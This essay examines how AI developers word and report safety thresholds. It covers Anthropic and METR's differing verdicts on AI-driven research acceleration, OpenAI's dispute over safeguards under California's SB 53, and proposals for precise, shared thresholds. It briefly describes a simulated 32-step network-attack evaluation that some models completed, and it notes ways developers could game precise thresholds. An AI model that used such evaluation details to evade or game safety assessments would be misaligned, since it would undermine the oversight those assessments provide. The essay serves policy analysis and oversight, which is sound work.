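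The threshold no longer includes the years 2018–2024, and Anthropic's illustration now starts from a baseline of 9-fold a year instead of 35-fold. The new figure is only an example, so it doesn't prove that Anthropic lowered the threshold, but two assessors who started from these different baselines could easily reach different verdicts.

### What Anthropic and METR concluded

Anthropic published its August risk report on the 14th. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its products. Anthropic did not yet believe its research was going twice as fast as it would without AI. A commentary on the security blog rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company rated the risk from automated research as low.

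METR worked on its assessment from mid-August to late October. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training methods and computing power, headcounts, and staff surveys, and it interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic refused a few of its requests for data. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

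Besides reviewing the August verdict, METR published a longer study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

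Anthropic and METR differed on several separate points, some of which were hardly disagreements. The headlines made this look like a flat contradiction, with Anthropic saying "less than twice" and METR saying "twice".

### Which models, and when?

Anthropic's August verdict covered the models it had on 15 July, while METR's estimate of about 2 was for October. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training two internal models in between, Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October. Both count towards METR's October estimate, but Anthropic couldn't have included them in its August verdict.

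The table shows how much the estimates vary by model and method. The figures for the two system cards come from thezvi. The 1.97 and Toby Ord's 1.4 come from a podcast essay by Luisa Rodriguez of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

| Source of the estimate | Basis | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report | Models up to 15 July | Less than 2 |
| METR's calculation | Anthropic's private figures | 1.97 |
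| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic's estimate in September | At least 1.5 |
| System card for a Haiku model | Without the latest internal models | About 1.7 |
| METR's benchmark trend | Includes the latest internal models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's overall judgement | All its evidence, as of October | About 2 (1.3 to 3) |
| Toby Ord's reading | Benchmark trend, allowing for a one-off jump | 1.4 |

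Anthropic could have been right about July even if progress had doubled by October, so to find a real disagreement we have to compare verdicts on the same models. We can do this with METR's review because its statement that a crossing was plausible is about the July models. The difference in dates therefore explains only part of the gap.

### How fast was progress?

METR's benchmark estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If we treat that interval as a rough probability distribution, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is 2 or more.

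The estimate of 1.97 is even closer to the threshold. It is literally compatible with Anthropic's statement that progress had sped up by "less than a factor of 2". At 1.97 times the old rate, a year brings the progress that used to take 23.6 months, compared with 24 months at exactly twice the rate. The difference is about 11 days of progress at the old rate, which no existing test could detect.

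Ord, a philosopher, thinks the acceleration could be much smaller. Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. If the jump explains part of the steeper line, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. Zvi Mowshowitz, on thezvi, accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing a single step at Mythos and no other change, but he thinks the newer internal models rule this out because they continue the steeper trend.

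Rodriguez reports that METR repeated its analysis using different statistical methods and benchmarks, and leaving out certain models, and nearly always got a figure of around 2. But Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with its rivals' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or may have tuned its models less closely to the tests.

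These disagreements are all about facts, so better measurements could in principle settle them. But outsiders can't do much to help, because the main evidence they can see is the benchmark trend, and the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris points out that this trend wasn't METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR did see the redacted evidence, but writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain.

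The disagreement is also about wording. Anthropic's threshold concerns AI's "aggregate capabilities", while METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, such as programming problems with a correct answer. Nobody knows whether messier work has sped up as much. An assessor who thinks "aggregate" includes that work could accept METR's figure and still say the evidence doesn't show a doubling.

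### Twice as fast as what?

METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with Anthropic's earlier progress. In August, according to Benzinga, Anthropic compared the pace of its research with the pace it would have without AI. These comparisons give different answers even when the assessors agree on the facts.

Rodriguez reports that METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Suppose progress used to run at a rate of 1 and now runs at 2. AI then accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the rate without AI would be 1.2. Anthropic is therefore progressing twice as fast as it used to, but only 2 ÷ 1.2 = 1.67 times as fast as it would without AI. On METR's October figures, Anthropic's August statement would still be true.

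The policy's wording is unclear about which comparison counts. The phrase "in the absence of significant AI contributions" comes after both "the rate we'd expect" and the fastest rate observed. If it applies to both, Anthropic has to compare its progress with what it would expect without AI, and 1.67 is not enough. If it applies only to the fastest rate observed, "the rate we'd expect" could be a forecast from past trends, and METR's figure of 2 is right at the threshold.

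Anthropic probably meant the forecast. If the threshold compared progress with what it would be without AI, AI would be responsible for the doubling by definition, and Anthropic would hardly have needed a separate condition about the cause. Anthropic could settle the question by adding a footnote that says which comparison it meant.

The historical baseline is also open to question. Anthropic's staff were already using AI before October 2025. If AI had sped up progress by 10% in that period (an invented figure), the recent rate would be 1.9 × 1.1 = 2.09 times the rate without AI's help, which is above the threshold. But the policy refers to the fastest extended progress, not the average. If Anthropic's fastest three generations without significant AI help had improved 10% faster than METR's baseline, the speed-up would be only 1.9 ÷ 1.1 = 1.73.

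### How much of it was due to AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. According to Rodriguez, METR thinks hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. The timing also suggests AI as a cause, because progress sped up around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. METR still thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

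Most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure is redacted, so readers can't check it. But the verdict doesn't depend on the exact figure, because the policy requires only that automation is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling. Someone who put its share at 50% would presumably accept that too. Anthropic doesn't seem to dispute this point. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, replied to METR that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

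The staff surveys show how much the April 2026 definition matters. The Indian Express reports that employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, while progress in the models' capabilities had only about doubled. If Anthropic had defined the threshold in April by researchers' productivity, its employees' answers would have been far above it. People are poor judges of how much AI helps them, as METR's own trial with programmers showed, but these employees would have to be overestimating by a factor of more than six for the true figure to be below 2.

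### What has to be plausible?

In Anthropic's policy, "plausible" applies only to the cause of the doubling, and Anthropic must observe or expect the doubling itself. When METR wrote that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, it applied the word to the whole verdict.

The two verdicts may not conflict. Suppose Anthropic and METR both thought there was a 40% chance that progress had doubled by July. Anthropic could honestly say it didn't believe its models had crossed the threshold, and METR could honestly say it was plausible they had. They would agree about the model and differ only in how they reported their uncertainty.

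They might still disagree about how sure a developer should be before it says "crossed". The policy doesn't specify how likely a doubling must be before Anthropic "expects" it. Further measurements of the July models might make the question irrelevant by showing that progress was clearly faster or slower than the threshold requires. Otherwise, the answer depends on the threshold's purpose. METR describes it as an "early warning threshold", and an early warning is of little use if it comes only after the danger is more likely than not. A developer could reply that a crossing commits it to ambitious security projects and detailed logging, which it shouldn't begin on mere suspicion.

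The wording gives some support to an early warning. Anthropic allowed itself to act on an expected doubling as well as an observed one, and it required only a plausible cause. It would be odd to accept a plausible cause but wait for near-certainty about the rate. But "expect" normally means more than "consider possible", so Anthropic's August verdict was a defensible reading of the text.

This also explains how METR could find a crossing plausible and still agree that the risk was low. The threshold concerns how quickly AI is improving, and fast improvement can signal coming danger while current models are still fairly safe. In its review of the February report, METR had made the opposite point, that research could become dangerously fast before AI fully automated it. A reader who takes "crossed" to mean "dangerous" will misunderstand both reviews.

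The dispute over the July models seems to have been mainly about measurements too imprecise to settle a close case. Anthropic could resolve the doubts about the baseline and "aggregate" by clarifying its policy. Of the disputed issues, how sure Anthropic should be is the most like a negotiation.

### Anthropic's reply and a second verdict

McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Scripps News, he also said Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

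Later in November, Anthropic addressed the threshold again in an updated filing for its planned stock market listing, but accounts of the filing differ. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic now says it has crossed the threshold, based on both its current pace and what it expects from its next models, and is still evaluating the implications. Zinner also describes the threshold as met. However, UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch article, says only that Anthropic may soon reach it and has not identified any current model as having crossed it.

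The words "observe or expect" may explain the difference. Anthropic can consider the first condition met if it expects its next models to show a doubled rate of progress, even if no existing model has shown one. One journalist could then reasonably report that Anthropic had met its threshold, while another could report that none of its current models had crossed it.

Neither account shows that the August verdict was wrong, because the filing is about later evidence and future models. But according to UA.News, Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that it had not always recognised significant accelerations immediately and might fail to do so in future. That is a reason to give somewhat less weight to its "not crossed" verdicts on this threshold, including the August one, particularly in close cases.

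### When the verdict isn't in dispute

People can also agree on a verdict and disagree about what it requires. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in cybersecurity as a precaution. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not applied all the safeguards that its framework required for a model with that rating, in particular those against a model acting against its developers' wishes. It argued that OpenAI had therefore broken SB 53, a new California law that requires large AI developers to follow their own published frameworks.

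OpenAI denied this. According to Fortune, the company said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It didn't think GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

The two sides disagreed mainly about what OpenAI's framework said. Both accepted the High rating for the sake of argument, so better measurements of the model's hacking ability wouldn't have helped. OpenAI's reading makes some sense given the purpose of the safeguards, since a model that can't work alone for long is less able to cause trouble. But a developer that explains a condition only when it releases a model can't expect outsiders to have read the framework that way beforehand.

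There was also a factual question about how autonomous the model was, which would matter only if OpenAI's reading was correct. Nobody could rule on Anthropic and METR's differences over wording, but California's attorney general can enforce SB 53 against OpenAI, so a court could eventually have to decide what OpenAI's framework required.

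## How a report can state what its verdict means

Courts and readers would have less to argue about if developers said what a verdict meant when they gave it. Six pieces of information would be enough for most readers:

1. What the assessors measured, and how uncertain the measurement is, stated separately from the verdict.
2. Which reading of the threshold they used, and when they settled on it.
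3. Which other admissible readings would have led to the same verdict.
4. How the wording has changed since the last verdict, and what the verdict would have been under the old wording.
5. Whether the developer is asserting that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or only taking a precaution.
6. Who made the decision.

The list is a synthesis. Existing rules and proposals include parts of it, but none of those compared below calls for stating which other readings would give the same verdict, or whether the verdict is an assertion or a precaution.

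### What each item adds

If a report gives the measurements separately from the verdict, readers can apply their own standard. Anthropic did this fairly well in its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5. In one test related to novel weapons, a model designs RNA sequences and predicts how well other sequences will work. Anthropic considers a result notable if it beats the 75th percentile of 57 skilled human participants, and Opus 5 did so on both tasks. But Anthropic regards the test as "necessary but insufficient", so this result didn't decide the verdict.

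Anthropic relied partly on an experiment outside its usual tests. It gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30proteins that would bind one muscle protein but not a very similar one. Mythos 5, which Anthropic had already judged to be below the threshold, delivered all 30. Opus 5 had two attempts. In one it dropped the requirement to avoid the similar protein and delivered 17 unranked designs, and in the other it delivered nothing. Readers know that there were only three runs and that Anthropic used an early version of Opus 5, so they can decide how much the failures show.

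Readers also need to know which reading of the threshold the developer used and when the developer chose it. In the nine-pair example, someone who knew the reading learned more than four times as much about the model from "not crossed" as someone who didn't. The date matters because a developer that chose its reading before testing can't have chosen it to fit the results.

Suppose tests show that a model raises a novice's chance of success by 7 percentage points, give or take 2, and the threshold's wording allows any required rise from 3 to 12 points. The developer can report that the model has crossed the threshold if the required rise is 5 points or less, and has not crossed it if the required rise is more than 9. For readings in between, the evidence doesn't settle the verdict. More testing could help only with those, so reporting the verdicts for all the readings lets readers see how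 much of a dispute it might resolve.

If a threshold has 108 readings, a developer could just mention the one or two choices that would reverse its verdict instead of listing every reading in a table.

In a related proposal for outside audits, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that each finding include its assumptions and the conditions under which it holds, and that it lapse when those assumptions fail. For example, Anthropic found that Opus 5 often got stuck checking its own work. If better supporting software fixed this, one reason for the verdict would be gone, even though the model hadn't changed.

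Developers already report some changes of wording. Anthropic's August risk report has a section on them, including an entry for the novel-weapons threshold. Anthropic could also have judged one model under both the old and new wordings.

A report can say in one sentence whether its verdict is a precaution. Naming who decided is almost as easy, but the developer should also explain what any outsiders were asked to do. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that outside testing of Claude Opus 5.5 was consistent with its verdict on automated research. METR (2026), which did some of that testing, explains that it was not trying to verify compliance with any specific threshold. Readers who saw only the word "consistent" might have thought METR had confirmed the verdict. METR drafted a summary of its work, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

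### Rewriting the finding on Claude Opus 5.5

The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 covers novel weapons in four sentences. Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern known weapons, "but not CB-2 capabilities", which concern novel ones. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5.5 "differed only modestly" from Claude Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that kept that model below the threshold. Anthropic says these weaknesses limit how well the model can substitute for scarce human expertise. It released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

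The table rearranges this finding to follow the list above. The history of the wording comes from Anthropic's policy. A cell is blank where the answer isn't in the summary, although it may be elsewhere in the card.

| Item | Claude Opus 5.5 and novel weapons |
|---|---|
| Measured degree | Modestly different from Mythos 5.1, with several of the same weaknesses |
| Uncertainty of the measurement | |
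| Reading used | The model must be able to substitute for scarce human expertise |
| When Anthropic settled how to apply those words | |
| Other readings with the same verdict | |
| Changes of wording since May 2026 | None |
| Verdict under the wording used before May 2026 | |
| Assertion or precaution | Apparently an assertion that the model has not crossed |
| Who decided | |

The word "apparently" is there because Anthropic's wording varies. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it "judged" the model, "with some uncertainty", to have CB-1 capabilities but to fall short of CB-2. For Opus 5.5, it wrote that it "treats" the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Precaution could explain treating a model as having a dangerous capability, but not treating it as lacking one, so Anthropic presumably means that Opus 5.5 has not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

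The summary for Opus 5.5 doesn't repeat the remark about uncertainty, although its verdict depends on the one for Mythos 5.1. A reader who thinks there is a 15% chance that Mythos 5.1 has crossed the threshold should think roughly the same about Opus 5.5. If the modest differences favour Opus 5.5, the chance should be a little higher, but the summary doesn't say which model did better.

Anthropic's wording also leaves open what it takes to "functionally substitute" for a specialist. The next table gives four possible readings and the verdict a reader could reach under each from the summary alone.

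| What the model must be able to do | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A leading specialist's whole job, reliably and with nobody correcting it | Not crossed | It still has several weaknesses that limit it as a substitute |
| The whole job, with recent PhDs correcting its mistakes | Unsettled | The summary doesn't say whether they could make up for the weaknesses |
| The whole job, but only on some attempts | Unsettled | The summary gives no success rates |
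| Only the design of the weapon, as well as a specialist could do it | Unsettled | The summary gives no results for separate stages |

The reading with the PhDs is probably closest to what Anthropic intends, since its policy describes a well-resourced team using the model in place of a world-leading specialist. The last reading is doubtful because the policy refers to every step from design to spread. Nothing in the summary supports a verdict of "crossed" under any of the four readings.

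Opus 5.5 may well fall short on all of them, and Anthropic's assessors may know this. They could have added a sentence to tell readers, for instance that even a team of recent PhDs could not have worked around the model's weaknesses.

Outside testing doesn't fill the gap. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR among the evaluators that tested the model before release. METR looked at AI research, and the announcement doesn't say whether Frontier Design looked at biology.

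### What existing rules ask for

Three sets of rules address part of this problem. In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. Developers who follow it report how they built and graded each test, how they got the best performance out of the model, how many times they ran the test and how uncertain the scores are. They also report what results would have changed their conclusion, which helps readers work out what standard they used.

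The European Union published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in the same year. Developers don't have to sign it, but those that do must send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, explaining why they consider the risks acceptable, how much safety margin they left, how they made the decision, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate their justification. The public may see only a summary of the report or none of it.

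California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, including the thresholds they use, and to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders were involved. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. California still has to work out, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be.

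| | STREAM | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree and uncertainty | In detail | Test results | Summary of results |
| Reading used | Results that would have changed the conclusion | Safety margins | Thresholds described in the framework |
| Other readings with the same verdict | No | No | No |
| Changes of wording | No | Log of changes to the framework | Reasons for material changes |
| Assertion or precaution | No | No | No |
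| Who decided | Disagreements among experts | How the developer decided | Role of outside evaluators |

The EU's question about when a justification would stop holding comes closest to covering other readings. But a developer could answer it by mentioning new software or a new kind of attacker, without saying what would follow if "substitute" meant something slightly different.

Rules about reports can't do much if the frameworks behind the reports are unclear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the industry's best practice on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could improve a lot by copying one another.

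All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Some had also weakened their commitments. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily distinguish a sensible adjustment from a retreat. The scores cover only what companies wrote down, so a company might be careful in practice despite a poor framework, or ignore a good one.

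### Turning a cyber threshold into a number

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a more ambitious remedy. They want to replace the companies' different wordings with a common minimum and a shared way of measuring it, while leaving each company free to be stricter. For misuse of AI, their procedure has roughly four steps:

1. Compare the companies' wordings and decide which ones describe a similar danger.
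2. Estimate the expected harm with and without AI for each type of attack. This is the number of attempts per year, times the chance that each succeeds, times the harm from a success.
3. Adjust the extra harm for how widely the developer releases the model.
4. Choose a test that tracks the danger, and a result on it that counts as crossing.

Here is an invented example of the second and third steps. Criminals attempt a certain attack 1,000 times a year, 10% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million, so the expected harm is $200 million a year. AI raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 20%, so the expected harm rises to $600 million. The extra harm is $400 million a year if anyone can use the model. If releasing it only to vetted customers cuts exposure to a tenth, the extra harm is $40 million.

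Anterola and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks, which covers automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", describes roughly the same harm as Google DeepMind's, which covers extra expected harm "at severe scale". Anthropic has no cyber threshold, and neither it nor Google DeepMind has an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical threshold.

Their test is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. A model crosses the lowest common threshold if it completes the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. Assessors must fix the number of trials and the supporting software in advance, and the model gets 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) for each trial. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of their ten trials. GPT-5.5 completed two and Mythos Preview completed six, so both crossed the threshold.

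This is far more precise than "reasonably hardened targets", but it still involves some judgement. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, to stop a single lucky trial from deciding the verdict. But with the type of interval they use, one success always puts the lower end above zero, so a lucky trial can still decide the verdict. One success in ten, for example, gives an interval from about 0.25% to 45%.

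The number of trials also matters. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all of ten trials, but a 0.6% chance of failing all of 100. If assessors instead required the lower end of the interval to be above 5%, a model would need three successes in ten, and GPT-5.5 would not have crossed the threshold.

The paper's estimates of harm are much less certain than its test results. On its central assumptions, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public-release level to keep the extra harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that a public release would cause about $67 billion of extra harm a year. The estimate starts from a figure for worldwide cybercrime that could be between $100 billion and $1 trillion, and the authors describe their inputs as illustrative.

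They say the lowest threshold would stand even if all the harm figures changed, because they based it on when models first completed the attack. The threshold therefore comes from a jump in test results in April 2026 and does not follow from any company's wording. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution, for example, but the model would not have crossed the common threshold.

Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose any number for biology. Their method can therefore show what evidence is missing, but it can't yet supply a number to replace the wording of the threshold that Anthropic applied to Opus 5.5.

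### Should every threshold be precise?

The main arguments for precise thresholds are accountability and comparability. Stelling and colleagues found that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. Anterola and colleagues add that a company with a lax or unverifiable threshold pressures its rivals to match it. With a shared numerical threshold, a customer or regulator could see that one company had released a model without the safeguards another would have used.

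California's SB 53 strengthens the case for a shared threshold. The state can fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A precise threshold makes violations easier to prove, so the law gives developers a reason to keep their thresholds vague. A threshold that applied to every company would remove that reason, but Anterola and colleagues point out that no existing body could enforce one.

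Precise thresholds are easier to game, however. A developer that knows which network attack will decide the verdict could leave similar material out of the model's training, or stop training just before the model first succeeds. Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting audit criteria from gaming. Assessors can make gaming harder by keeping the test secret or changing it regularly, but outsiders can't check a secret test. Developers can also game vague thresholds by choosing a convenient reading after seeing the results, which may be even harder for outsiders to detect.

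A number can also suggest more knowledge than anyone has. Stelling and colleagues, for example, acknowledge that their scoring of the twelve frameworks involved subjective judgement, but few readers will remember that when they see "34%". A supporter of precision could reply that a rough number is easier to criticise than an adjective. Someone who thinks three successes in ten is too many can suggest another number, whereas it is hard to say what would be wrong with "significantly".

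Precise rules also miss cases that nobody foresaw. In the simulated network attack, the model always starts from the same point of entry, so the test doesn't measure how well it can get in. Suppose an attacker can get into a company either by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw, and each has a 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 19%. A model that raises the chance of tricking an employee to 60% would increase the total to 64%, but it might still score zero on the network test. An assessor who applied OpenAI's wording could take that help into account.

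Legal philosophers have made a similar case for vague laws. In *The Value of Vagueness* (2011), Timothy Endicott argues that precision has drawbacks, because a precise rule can be arbitrary. For example, a law against child neglect could specify how many minutes a parent may leave a child of each age alone. Such a law would punish some careful parents and excuse some careless ones, while a vague ban lets a court consider what happened in each case.

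Jeremy Waldron argues in *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action* (2011) that vague rules can guide people by making them think. A driver who must go at a reasonable speed has to consider the road, the weather and the traffic. In *Torture and Positive Law* (2005), he questions whether everyone who wants an exact limit is entitled to one. A taxpayer can fairly ask exactly how much he may deduct, but a man who wants to push his wife around has no legitimate interest in knowing how far he can go before it counts as domestic violence. Similarly, a developer arguably shouldn't need to know exactly how much help with a biological weapon counts as significant, because it should stay well away from providing any.

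These are good arguments for vague law, but they depend on someone independent applying it. Drivers don't decide whether their own speed was reasonable, and parents don't decide whether they neglected their children, but a developer decides whether its own model has crossed the threshold and usually benefits from a lenient answer. Endicott's and Waldron's arguments therefore support vague thresholds that outside assessors apply more than ones that companies apply to their own models, as most do now.

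Traffic law combines the two approaches. Many countries have both a numerical speed limit and an offence of careless driving, so a driver who stays under the limit can still be guilty of careless driving. A safety framework could likewise add a numerical floor to a vague threshold. A model that reached the floor would automatically get the safeguards, but one that fell short could still cross the threshold on other evidence. Assessors could then respond to a model that is only good at tricking employees, and a developer would gain less by keeping a model's score just below the floor.

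This seems better than making every threshold fully precise, at least where a reasonable test exists. In biology, such a test may not exist, but developers can still explain how they interpret the threshold's wording.

### What fuller disclosure would cost

Publishing detailed results can do harm. If a developer explains which weakness stops its model from replacing a weapons scientist, it also tells attackers which part of the work they need to do themselves. Published test questions may end up in the training data of later models, which makes the test useless. Rivals can also learn from the details, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for redacting METR's study.

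These drawbacks come almost entirely from publishing measurements. A developer can say when it decided how to interpret the threshold, whether its verdict is a precaution and who approved it without helping attackers. For the sensitive parts, Brundage and colleagues suggest that the public could get a redacted version of an audit, while the company's board and in some cases regulators see the full report. The public would still have to trust those who had seen the full report, but would know that someone other than the assessors had checked.

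Fuller reports also take time, and assessors have little of it before a release. METR tested Opus 5.5 over 10 business days and called its evaluation preliminary. But assessors can hardly apply a threshold without interpreting it, so writing down their interpretation should add little work. Checking which other interpretations would reverse the verdict takes longer, but assessors could do this only for close cases.

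A more serious worry is that developers will become less candid. Anthropic didn't have to admit that it was less sure about Mythos 5 than about earlier models, and if critics or prosecutors use such admissions against companies, companies will stop making them. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might encourage lawyers to cut anything that isn't required. But the law makes an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A developer that honestly reports its doubts and how it interpreted the threshold should have little to fear from that rule, even if its verdict proves wrong.
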